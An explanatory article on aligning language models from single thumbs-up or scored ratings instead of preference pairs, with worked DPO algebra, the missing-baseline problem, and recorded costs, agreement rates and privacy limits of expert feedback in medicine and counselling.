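# Learning from unpaired preference data, and the cost of pairwise comparisons in sensitive domains

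## Preference pairs, single ratings and the missing baseline

Alignment from human feedback is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using people's judgements of its responses to prompts, such as questions. By this stage the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and it has usually also gone through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example responses. Human judgements add information about what to avoid, which imitation lacks because it treats every example as good.

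Most developers collect these judgements as preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. The format suits the standard training methods, but it rarely matches the way people use a chatbot. A patient who asks a clinic's chatbot a question gets one answer and may give it a thumbs up, a thumbs down or no rating. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that most data in user logs has this single-response form and that preference datasets "do not occur naturally in the wild". Someone has to set up the comparison and find a judge. In the sensitive domains of healthcare and personal services (counselling, coaching, companionship and personal assistance), that judge is often a licensed expert or the client, which makes pairs expensive.

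Unpaired feedback is a judgement of a single response. Whether it can replace preference pairs depends on a short algebraic argument, which requires a few definitions.

### From preferences to a loss

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, π. It gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y | x). The reference model, π₀, is a frozen copy of the model at the start of training. The reward r(x, y) is a number for how good y is as a response to x. Nobody can measure it directly, so training methods infer it from judgements.

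Developers want a policy whose responses earn high rewards, but a policy that chases reward alone can lose other qualities on the way, grammatical text among them. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the log-ratio, log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], over the responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and grows as they diverge. The positive constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

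What links rewards to preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a judge prefers one response a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. The model is a fairly strong assumption. For instance, it can't represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

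Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two steps. Developers first fit a separate reward model to preference pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula. They then have the policy generate responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy to raise the penalised objective. RLHF works, but Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe it as often slow and quite unstable in practice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs.

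### The term that cancels

The shortcut exists because the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy, π⋆, is

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. That number is Z(x), the partition function. It equals the average of exp(r / β) over all the responses the reference model might give to x, so it depends on the prompt and on no response in particular. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

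β log [π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

The left-hand side, β times the log-ratio, is the policy's implicit reward for a response. For the optimal policy, this equals the true reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt.

Now take two responses to the same prompt and subtract one equation from the other. The term β log Z(x) stands in both, and it cancels. The difference in implicit reward equals the difference in true reward, which is all that the Bradley–Terry formula needs. Putting one into the other yields the DPO loss:

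loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Everything in it is easy to compute. Two models each assign a probability to two given texts, and that is the whole calculation.

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. In answer A, the chatbot warns her that the combination can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, and advises her to check with a pharmacist. In answer B, it tells her to go ahead. A physician prefers A. At some point in training, the log-ratio is 4 for A and −2 for B, so the policy is about 55 times as likely as the reference model to give answer A and about a seventh as likely to give B. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.2. They differ by 0.6, so the DPO loss is −log σ(0.6), about 0.437. The loss was log 2, about 0.693, at the start of training, when the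 policy and reference model were identical and both log-ratios were zero.

Because of this cancellation, the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so the good answer can become less likely without the loss rising. If both log-ratios in the example fall by 5, to −1 and −7, the gap is still 6 and the loss is still 0.437, but the policy is now less likely than the reference model to give the good answer. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this kind of fall likelihood displacement, and they found that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out pairs whose two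 responses were too similar in the model's internal representation largely fixed the problem.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) also argue, in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, that when both responses in a pair are better than what the policy currently produces, the loss still favours one at the expense of the other. If both are dangerous, the loss still promotes the less dangerous one. Rating each response separately would record that both were good, or that neither was.

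### One answer and one rating

Suppose instead that the chatbot shows the patient only answer A and she presses thumbs up. The implicit reward of A is 0.4, as before. There is no second response to subtract, so β log Z(x) does not cancel, and without knowing its value nobody can tell whether 0.4 is too high or too low.

Suppose a thumbs up is worth a reward of 1 and a thumbs down 0. If 90% of the reference model's answers to the question would earn a thumbs up, β log Z(x) is about 0.99. The optimal implicit reward for a liked answer is then about 0.01, which corresponds to a log-ratio of 0.1. Answer A's log-ratio of 4 is far too high, because almost any answer would have pleased the patient and there is little to gain by favouring A. If only 1% of the reference model's answers would earn a thumbs up, β log Z(x) is about 0.54 and the optimal log-ratio is 4.6, so A's log-ratio is too low. The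 policy should therefore make A less likely in the first case and more likely in the second, although the answer and the rating are the same.

Every method that learns from unpaired feedback must therefore supply a baseline, a level against which a single response's reward counts as good or bad. The exact baseline is β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's responses. Estimating it directly means sampling many of those responses and rating them all. Matrenok and colleagues calculated that this would take roughly 10⁴⁰ samples when rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1. Because of the exponential, a response one standard deviation above the mean counts about 22,000 times as much as a response at the mean, and most of the total comes from responses some ten standard deviations up, which no realistic sample will contain. Z(x) is easier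 to estimate from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because it then depends only on the share of answers that people would like. But estimating that share still takes many rated answers to the same prompt, which is more work than collecting a preference pair.

Practical methods use a substitute for the missing baseline. Ethayarajh and colleagues' Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) estimates one baseline for each small batch of training examples. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces BCO, which uses the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of liked and disliked responses. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes the choice of baseline as the main difference between KTO and BCO. Richemond and colleagues' Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) learns a separate baseline for each prompt. *Anchored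 Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) includes an unpaired variant that uses the crudest option, a baseline fixed at zero.

The baseline's effect is less clear in practice than in the algebra. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the baseline from KTO, a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 52.6 to 49.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, and from 53.5 to 49.5 on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. Scores on two other benchmarks hardly changed. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* reports that either KTO or its zero-baseline variant clearly won on each dataset, but neither won overall. KTO sometimes took 60% longer to train.

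Richemond and colleagues show that a single constant recovers the optimal policy if the right baseline is the same for every prompt, which suggests that a constant should do harm when the right baseline varies. It varies widely for a clinic's chatbot, which handles questions about both opening hours and drug interactions. One constant will overrate answers to the easy questions and underrate answers to the hard ones.

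### What people leave behind instead of pairs

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of alignment data, sorts feedback into point-wise, pair-wise and group-wise, by whether it concerns one response, two or several. Point-wise feedback comes in several forms, and the missing baseline poses a slightly different problem for each.

Binary ratings are the simplest single ratings. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* describes chatbots for rheumatology patients that 13 German centres promoted between September 2025 and January 2026. After each response, patients could press "like" or "dislike", and those who disliked it could pick a main reason from a list that included factual inaccuracy, unsafe content and lack of detail. These reasons are useful because a dislike alone does not distinguish a wrong answer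 from one that is too short, so training on it may correct the wrong fault.

Numerical scores are finer-grained, but their effect in training depends on the baseline. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, runs a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' decisions for errors. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report a safety audit of an early version. Penda's quality team scored the tool's output in 100 randomly chosen cases from 1 (actively harmful) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes, and could not score one case because it lacked documentation. Penda collected the scores to check safety, not to train a model, but they can illustrate this. The average was about 4.5, so a training method that used it as the baseline would push the model away from answers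 that scored 4, even though the audit's scale places them above neutral.

Users' scores are sparser and harder to attach to a response. *Experience developing a pediatric medical chatbot in Singapore* reports that users rated only 6 or 7% of the sessions that the chatbot handled alone, and that each rating, on a five-point scale, covered the whole session. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports even less specific opinions, from a survey of people who use chatbots for something close to counselling. About four in five found them rather or very helpful, while 11% had had negative experiences, such as feeling misunderstood or being flattered. Because these opinions are about a service, no training method can use them until somebody ties them to particular responses.

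Companionship apps collect reactions, many of which users give without meaning to rate anything. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company recorded "love", thumbs-up and thumbs-down emoji, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. The team used only continuation and the thumbs up to select training examples. It found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and drew its main reward from pairs ranked by trained annotators. A user may also keep chatting for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the last reply.

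Edits arise wherever a professional has to approve a draft. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 physicians at a large academic hospital could start from a drafted reply or a blank one when answering patients' questions. They chose the draft in 58% of 919 replies, and then adjusted it. An edit falls between paired and unpaired data. It leaves two texts for one prompt, the draft and the revision, which a developer can treat as a pair even though nobody compared two independent answers.

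But the physician often has information that the model does not. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied AI-drafted visit notes that clinicians had revised, from a collection of 30,000 encounters. They estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change with no support in the model's input. If the physician in the ibuprofen example adds a sentence about last week's kidney test, which was not in the model's input, training on the revised answer teaches the model to invent test results.

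The last kind of data is expert text with no judgement attached, such as answers that experts wrote for supervised fine-tuning. Hospitals also hold large numbers of discharge summaries written by clinicians, and Jeong and colleagues used those from 5,821 admissions in a public dataset as a guide to how clinicians would revise a draft. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) combines such text with a small set of genuine preference pairs. It uses the pairs to estimate the missing baseline, here a reward threshold that best separates preferred from rejected responses. Each unlabelled response then receives a pseudo-label, good if its reward is above the threshold and bad if it is below.

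## What expert comparisons cost in medicine and personal services

Papers on unpaired feedback usually justify it by the cost of collecting pairs. Lee and colleagues, who combine a few preference pairs with unlabelled text, say an expert comparison takes 5–10 minutes and costs $10–30. They cite two papers for these figures, but neither studies expert labour. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an early assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with the model and picked the better of two replies at each turn. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) discusses how developers must trade cost against quality, but gives no price for a comparison. The figures are best read as Lee and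 colleagues' own estimate.

An estimate of $10 for five minutes to $30 for ten minutes is reasonable for well-paid physicians, since it works out to $120 to $180 an hour. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid US physicians $200 an hour and physicians elsewhere $125 an hour to judge short clinical cases.

Comparisons that need no medical training are far cheaper. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large general-purpose preference dataset, reports that each pair took annotators between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10–0.70. A medical pair at $10 would cost at least 14 times as much. A developer can't simply make up the difference with more pairs. When the Skywork team added 12 million uncurated pairs to its starting set, the reward model hardly improved, whereas carefully selected pairs brought steady gains.

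### A recorded bill for 7,034 medical pairs

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports actual hours and payments. The project started with public collections of 103,575 questions that people had put to chatbots, each with two competing answers and a preference label that mostly reflected the judgement of ordinary users. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked out the medical questions, which left 7,034 pairs.

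Three physicians then independently chose the better answer in each pair, and the majority decided. For each question, GPT-5.1 used both answers and the physicians' choice to draft a rubric, a list of 7 to 20 criteria that a good answer should meet. One physician suggested corrections and another audited the result, and they repeated this until both accepted the rubric. About three-quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and the average rubric took 1.34 rounds.

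The 111 physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80, or 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per pair. Lyu and colleagues describe two jobs and attribute the hours to "these activities" without dividing them between the two, so the $2.16 may include pay for work other than the comparison.

If the hours cover both voting and reading rubrics, they include three votes per pair and an average of 2.7 readings of its rubric. That leaves less than a minute for each vote or reading, which is very little time to read a medical question and two chatbot answers. If the hours cover only the votes, each vote took 1.8 minutes and cost 72 cents. If they cover only the rubrics, the votes were an additional cost. In every case, the total excludes the cost of the questions and answers, which already existed.

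The hourly rate affects the cost per pair more than this ambiguity does. At $125 an hour, the same 632.2 hours would cost $11.23 per pair. At $200, they would cost $17.98 per pair, or about $126,000 for the whole set. These costs, based on ClinAlign's working time and Gourabathina and colleagues' rates, fit Lee and colleagues' range, but ClinAlign paid about a fifth of the range's lower end.

### What three votes buy

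ClinAlign's physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. It follows that any two of them agreed on about 70% of pairs. Some of that agreement is luck, and researchers correct for it with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Two people tossing coins agree half the time, so 70% agreement would give a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Lyu and colleagues report 0.47 for the three physicians together, which researchers usually describe as moderate agreement. A value above 0.40 implies a chance level below 50%, which could arise if the physicians were also able to call a tie.

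A single physician's vote matches the majority whenever all three physicians agree and two times in three when they split, which comes to 85% overall. Paying for the second and third votes therefore tripled the cost of labelling and changed about 15% of the labels.

Physicians who relabelled the pairs matched the users' original labels 60–64% of the time, only 6 to 10 percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. Lyu and colleagues take this gap as a sign that clinicians and lay users want systematically different things. The average does not show whether they differ over dangerous answers, where a physician's opinion matters most, or over style.

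Splits between physicians also add to the cost of the paired format. When two answers are about equally good, a physician has to read both carefully, but the resulting label provides little information. At $200 an hour, the pairs on which ClinAlign's physicians split would account for roughly $57,000 of the $126,000. Some of those splits will have been real disagreements about medicine, so near-ties would account for only part of the $57,000.

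### From comparisons to rubrics

Lyu and colleagues turned the physicians' comparisons into scores for single responses, rather than training on the pairs directly as DPO would. During training, the policy generated eight answers to each question. A second model, Qwen3-32B, scored each answer against the rubric, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of answers that scored above the average of the eight.

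To avoid paying physicians for every question, the team also worked with physicians to condense recurring rubric items into 119 reusable principles, organised by the urgency of the case, the uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. Under one principle for possibly urgent cases, for instance, the model should convey the seriousness calmly and give the next steps in order. For a new question, GPT-5.1 classifies the case, retrieves about 23 relevant principles and turns them into a rubric, so no physician has to see the question. The team produced rubrics for 16,872 more questions this way.

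The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion parameters. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations, and a grader checks the model's answers against criteria. HealthBench Hard is a difficult subset of it. LLMEval-Med draws on health records and expert-designed scenarios.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
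| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Written from the principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Written from the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

Most of the improvement on HealthBench Hard came with the unrevised drafts. The physicians' revisions added 1.7 points there and 4.1 overall, while the safety and ethics score fell by 3.6. Adding questions that no physician had seen raised the HealthBench Hard score by another 2.8 points. Lyu and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so the smaller differences may be noise.

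The physicians' comparisons may have been necessary, because GPT-5.1 knew which answer the physicians preferred when it drafted the rubrics, and the principles came from the revised rubrics. The experiment did not include a version in which GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics from the users' labels, or from no labels at all, so it is unknown how much of the 16-point gain came from the physicians' comparisons.

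HealthBench also resembles the training, because both reward answers that satisfy a list of criteria. But the model also improved on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-v2, which are not specifically medical, where its score rose from 15.0 to 39.7 with the physician-revised rubrics. A larger model with 30 billion parameters rose from 15.0 to 33.4 on HealthBench Hard after training on the full set of questions.

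Lyu and colleagues held computation fixed and varied the number of distinct questions from 1,000 to 20,000. Performance rose throughout, most steeply up to 5,000. This suggests that a budget might be better spent on one vote for each of three questions than on three votes for one question, although the experiment did not vary the number of votes.

### Pay and working time elsewhere in medicine

Other medical projects took from under a minute to an hour per item. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 for a comparison that took about 30 minutes, including a check against detailed criteria, or about $8 an hour. At $200 an hour, the same half hour would cost $100, well above Lee and colleagues' range. If two physicians disagreed about a pair, a third, senior physician decided.

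The most expensive record is for annotation, not comparison. In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) had 13 oncologists read the notes of 121 lung cancer patients and trace the correct route through a national treatment guideline. A patient's notes averaged about 55,000 characters, roughly the length of a long book chapter, and took 46.5 minutes. At $500 an hour, that is $387.50 per patient. The team bought the work through a contractor, and the $500 may include the contractor's fee.

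Even that figure may be low. Eleven patients' notes went to two oncologists, bringing the total to 132 readings, which should have taken about 102 hours. Unell and colleagues report more than 130 hours. Training and quality control, which a per-item time leaves out, could explain the difference.

Less qualified annotators are cheaper by the hour, but more of their work may be unusable. In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) asked 36 physician trainees to answer exam questions about patients and then mark which sentences of the case mattered. The trainees took an average of 3.28 minutes per question. The researchers discarded a trainee's sentence labels for any question the trainee got wrong, and kept only 2,918 of 6,224 sets of labels. Each usable set therefore took about seven minutes of trainee time. The questions were hard, some with ten options, so routine work would probably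 waste less.

Two benchmark projects report physician pay in Asia. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, planned 60 minutes of physicians' time per case: 30 to create it and 15 for each of two reviewers. The average payment was about 11,000 yen, or roughly $70. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, gives the clearest price for unpaired expert feedback. Physicians in Bangladesh earned 5 taka, about four US cents, for rating a single response, and 20 taka for writing a reference answer. They averaged 360–450 taka an hour across both tasks. At that rate, 5 taka pays for 40 to 50 seconds of work.

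The last column of the table prices each project's working time at the US physicians' rate of $200 an hour.

| Project | Work on each item | Time | Recorded cost | Cost at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BanTMedQA* | Rating one response | about 40–50 seconds | about $0.04 | about $2.50 |
| Hao and colleagues | Answering a question and labelling its sentences | 3.3 minutes | – | $11 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Three votes on a pair, rubric review, or both | 5.4 minutes | $2.16 | $18 |
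| *ProMedical* | Comparing a pair and checking criteria | 30 minutes | $4 | $100 |
| Unell and colleagues | Tracing a patient's route through a guideline | 46.5 minutes | $387.50 | $155 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Creating a test case, with two reviews | 60 minutes (planned) | about $70 | $200 |

Hourly pay ranges from about $3 to $500 and varies more than working time does. Much of this variation reflects local wages. The Bangladeshi physicians earned 4–30% more than the hourly equivalent of an entry-level government doctor's pay. A developer can therefore cut costs sharply by hiring where wages are low, provided the question has the same answer everywhere. Answers often differ between countries because guidelines, available drugs and routes to a specialist differ. The Japanese project needed local physicians for similar reasons.

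*ProMedical* and *BanTMedQA* paid by the item, a method that Casper and colleagues warn rewards judges for cutting corners. They also cite a study in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

### How often physicians agree

Disagreement between experts raises costs because a project has to pay for several opinions on each item. Gourabathina and colleagues asked three physicians to read each version of a case and judge whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. On the original cases, agreement on the three questions was 91%, 95% and 93%, with kappas of 0.67, 0.79 and 0.73.

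Kappa is 0.67 despite 91% agreement because about 84% of the cases had the same answer. Two physicians who ignored the case and gave that answer 84% of the time would agree on 73% of cases by chance, and 91% is about two-thirds of the way from 73% to perfect agreement.

The oncologists in Unell and colleagues' study had a harder task, with 48 different final treatments in the data. For the 11 patients whose notes two oncologists read, the two chose the same treatment in only seven cases, so one specialist's opinion could not be treated as settled, even at $500 an hour. Chance explains little of the agreement, but 11 patients give only a rough estimate of the true rate.

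ClinAlign's kappa of 0.47 for comparisons is lower than any of Gourabathina and colleagues' figures for single cases. This is weak evidence against comparisons, because the judgements differ in more than format. Choosing between two long answers involves tone, completeness and emphasis, which play no part in deciding whether a patient should come in.

Unell and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the need for expert opinions. They gave a model each case several times and recorded how often its recommendations agreed with one another and with those of other models. They then trained a small classifier on these agreement rates to predict whether a recommendation was right. Given one right and one wrong recommendation, the classifier ranked the right one higher about 80% of the time on average, though one weak model whose errors were easy to spot inflated that figure. A clinic could use such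 a classifier to send experts only the doubtful cases, but training it still required the oncologists' annotations.

### What the second response adds

Most of these costs arise whenever an expert gives an opinion, whether on one response or two. The expert has to understand the case, and the project has to recruit her, train her and often pay a colleague to check her work. To find the extra cost of a pair, let c be the time needed to understand the case, v the time needed to check one response, and d the time needed to weigh two responses against each other. Then

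time for a single rating = c + v

time for a comparison = c + 2v + d

Generating the second response costs almost nothing, but having an expert read the responses is expensive. In the Japanese project, five commercial models together produced well over a thousand responses for $16.30, less than a cent each.

In the ibuprofen example, the question is one sentence long. Suppose the physician needs half a minute to understand it, two minutes to check each answer and half a minute to choose between them. Rating one answer then takes 2.5 minutes, and comparing two takes 5. At $200 an hour, the rating costs $8.33 and the comparison costs $16.67, so dropping the second answer halves the cost.

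Suppose an oncologist needs 40 minutes to read a patient's notes, three minutes to check each proposed treatment and one minute to choose between two. Rating one treatment takes 43 minutes and comparing two takes 47, so dropping the second saves less than 9% of the time. The times in both examples are invented, but in general a single rating saves a smaller share of the time when the case takes longer to read.

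The saving shrinks further if the developer counts responses instead of sessions. In the ibuprofen example, comparing two answers takes 5 minutes, the same as rating two answers singly. In the oncology example, comparing two proposals for one patient takes 47 minutes, while rating two proposals for two different patients takes 86 minutes. Once an expert has read a long record, showing her only one response is wasteful. She could also rate two responses separately, which would give the developer two unpaired ratings in about the time one comparison takes.

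Getting more than one opinion adds to the cost of both single ratings and pairwise comparisons. Gourabathina and colleagues paid for three readings of each case, and ClinAlign paid for three votes on each pair. Near-ties add a cost only to pairwise comparisons. An expert who rates two good answers separately can mark both as good and move on, but one who must choose between them may spend time on a difference that hardly matters.

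If an expert must still be hired to rate the single response, unpaired feedback saves at most about half the cost, and often much less. It can save more when someone makes the judgement anyway. The physicians who corrected drafted replies to patients were doing their ordinary work, as was the quality team that scored AI Consult's output in Nairobi, so their time was already part of the cost of care. Patients who press thumbs up charge nothing. The developer still pays to collect, clean and store these judgements.

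Patients' free ratings may be unreliable. Casper and colleagues list collecting data from a product's users as one way companies cut corners to save money, because such data can be biased or even deliberately poisoned. An expert might still have to check a sample of the ratings, which would bring back some of the cost.

### Privacy law and company policies

Privacy would remain an obstacle even if experts worked for free. To train on a judgement, a developer needs the text of the prompt and the response, and in medicine the prompt often describes a patient. Privacy law therefore restricts unpaired feedback as well as pairwise comparisons. Sharing a thumbs up without the conversation would be harmless, but a model could not learn from the rating alone.

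In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. They may use identifiable records to treat patients, arrange payment and run their services. Training a model for other customers generally goes beyond those purposes, so the developer needs the patient's written authorisation, a formal waiver for research, or records without identifying details. HIPAA also requires the client's specific authorisation for most uses of the private notes that therapists keep separate from the medical record.

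HIPAA generally does not cover apps that people choose for themselves, as many users of coaching and companionship chatbots do. State privacy laws and consumer-protection law may apply instead. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has no such gap, because it protects health data whichever organisation holds it, and it forbids using the data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. People can later withdraw that consent. A developer can then delete a rating from a dataset, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it is much harder.

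Removing identifying details is also harder in counselling than in much of medicine. Deleting a name and date of birth may be enough to disguise a question about ibuprofen, but an account of a divorce, a dismissal and a sister's illness can identify the client to anyone who knows her. A judge needs those details to assess the reply.

Hiring an outside expert makes the privacy problem worse because one more person sees the conversation, whether the expert rates one response or compares two. User feedback has the advantage that clients rate their own conversations, so no additional judge sees them.

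These limits help determine what researchers study. Unell and colleagues used real patients' notes with identifying details removed, but could not release them and did all their analysis inside a secure system. Lyu and colleagues avoided clinical records and used questions people had typed into chatbots. These are easier to share, but they differ from the cases a clinic's own chatbot would handle.

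Companies' own policies, which change often, add further limits. By early 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic could train on consumers' chats if the user's privacy settings allowed it, but by default they did not train on business customers' chats. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space for medical questions, and said it would not use conversations there to train its foundation models.

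OpenAI and Anthropic treated rated conversations differently from others. OpenAI told users that if they pressed thumbs up or thumbs down, it might train on the whole conversation, even if they had opted out of training. Anthropic likewise stored the whole conversation with the rating and reserved the right to train on it. Under such rules, a patient who presses thumbs up also gives permission for training, but may intend only to give an opinion. Pressing the button probably would not count as explicit consent to the use of health data under European law.

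### When only the client can judge

In counselling, the client is often the only person who can tell whether a reply helped. She knows what she left out of her message and what happened when she followed the advice. But she can judge only the reply she received, because a different one would have led to a conversation that never took place.

To get a pairwise comparison from a user, the service has to show her both replies before she acts on either, so her choice records which one reads better. If she instead rates a single reply a week later, she can take into account whether it helped. But few services wait that long to ask, and a thumbs up pressed within seconds can't reflect whether the reply helped either.

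Showing the client both replies can also be unsafe. In the ibuprofen example, the patient might follow the answer that tells her to go ahead. A physician can safely compare the same two answers because she won't act on either. A service could show the client only pairs in which both replies are safe, but it would have to pay an expert to check them first.

Pairwise comparisons also burden the client. Someone who came for help and has just written about suicidal thoughts would have to read two replies and choose between them before the conversation could continue. Bai and colleagues warned crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful replies that they might meet upsetting content, and often invited them to switch to a milder task. Unlike the client, those workers had agreed to judge responses for pay.

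A rating button is less demanding than a pairwise comparison because the user can ignore it, but even a small request for feedback can seem callous in a crisis. People who respond may also differ from those who don't. Users of the Singapore paediatric chatbot rarely left a rating, and in a service for people in distress, those with the worst experiences might be the least likely to leave one.

In the formula above, the client's time to understand the case is zero, and she reads the first reply anyway. Rating it takes her a second or two. Comparing it with another means reading a second full reply, which takes most of a minute if it is 200 words long. Single ratings therefore save a much larger share of a client's time than of an expert's.

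There is little direct evidence on what comparisons cost in counselling, coaching and companionship. All the expert prices above come from medicine. ClinAlign's principles include mental health support as one of 21 types of task, but its $15,172.80 covers all the medical questions together. Meta used trained annotators for its companion characters, but this does not show what a counsellor would charge for the same work.

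Without recorded costs, we can only make a rough estimate. Suppose a counsellor earns $100 an hour and judges replies that come late in a conversation. She spends 15 minutes reading the earlier conversation, two minutes reading each reply and, when comparing two replies, one minute choosing between them. A comparison would cost about $33 and a single rating about $28. Casper and colleagues note that long conversations make good feedback harder to collect within a fixed budget, and counselling consists largely of long conversations. In either case, the counsellor could say whether a reply followed good practice, but she would still have to guess whether it suited the client.

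## Whether people judge better by comparing or by rating

Asking an expert to rate one response instead of comparing two saves at most about half of their time. That saving doesn't help if a single rating is much less reliable than a comparison. There is good evidence that people judge two things more reliably side by side than one at a time, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927.

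### Strict and lenient raters

Suppose two physicians score three answers to the ibuprofen question from 1 to 5. One answer warns the patient and sends her to a pharmacist, one gives only a vague warning, and one tells her to go ahead. A lenient physician scores them 5, 4 and 3. A strict one scores them 3, 2 and 1. They agree completely about the order, but if the strict physician happens to rate the best answer and the lenient one rates the vague answer, the vague answer scores higher, 4 to 3. A simple model of a rating shows why:

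score = quality of the answer + leniency of the rater + random error

When one physician compares two answers, her leniency applies to both and cancels, much as β log Z(x) cancels in the DPO loss. She doesn't need to know what a 4 on a rating scale means, or to agree with anyone else about it.

Developers can also correct ratings by subtracting differences in strictness between raters, if each rater scores many answers. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) reports that one of two AI judges scored eight language models 0.73 to 1.12 points higher on average than the other did, although both ranked the eight identically. A developer could subtract most of that gap, but could not estimate a patient's strictness from a single thumbs up.

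### Noise and information

A score from 0 to 100 can show how much better one answer is than another, whereas a comparison gives only their order. Scores can also be converted into an order afterwards. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether this makes scores always at least as good as comparisons. They gave seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork site, to 100 people each, randomly assigning them either to estimate numbers or to choose the larger of two. The researchers then converted the estimates into an order and counted the errors. For the two tasks with no correct answer, the table shows how often people disagreed.

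| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines (disagreement) | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
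| Relevance of search results (disagreement) | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster than rating, and it was more accurate or more consistent every time. People evidently don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that the conversion argument relies on the false assumption that both formats have the same random error.

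The time savings from comparing may not carry over to chatbots. Counting every misspelling in a paragraph takes far longer than seeing which of two paragraphs has more, but giving a chatbot's response a thumbs up doesn't require counting anything.

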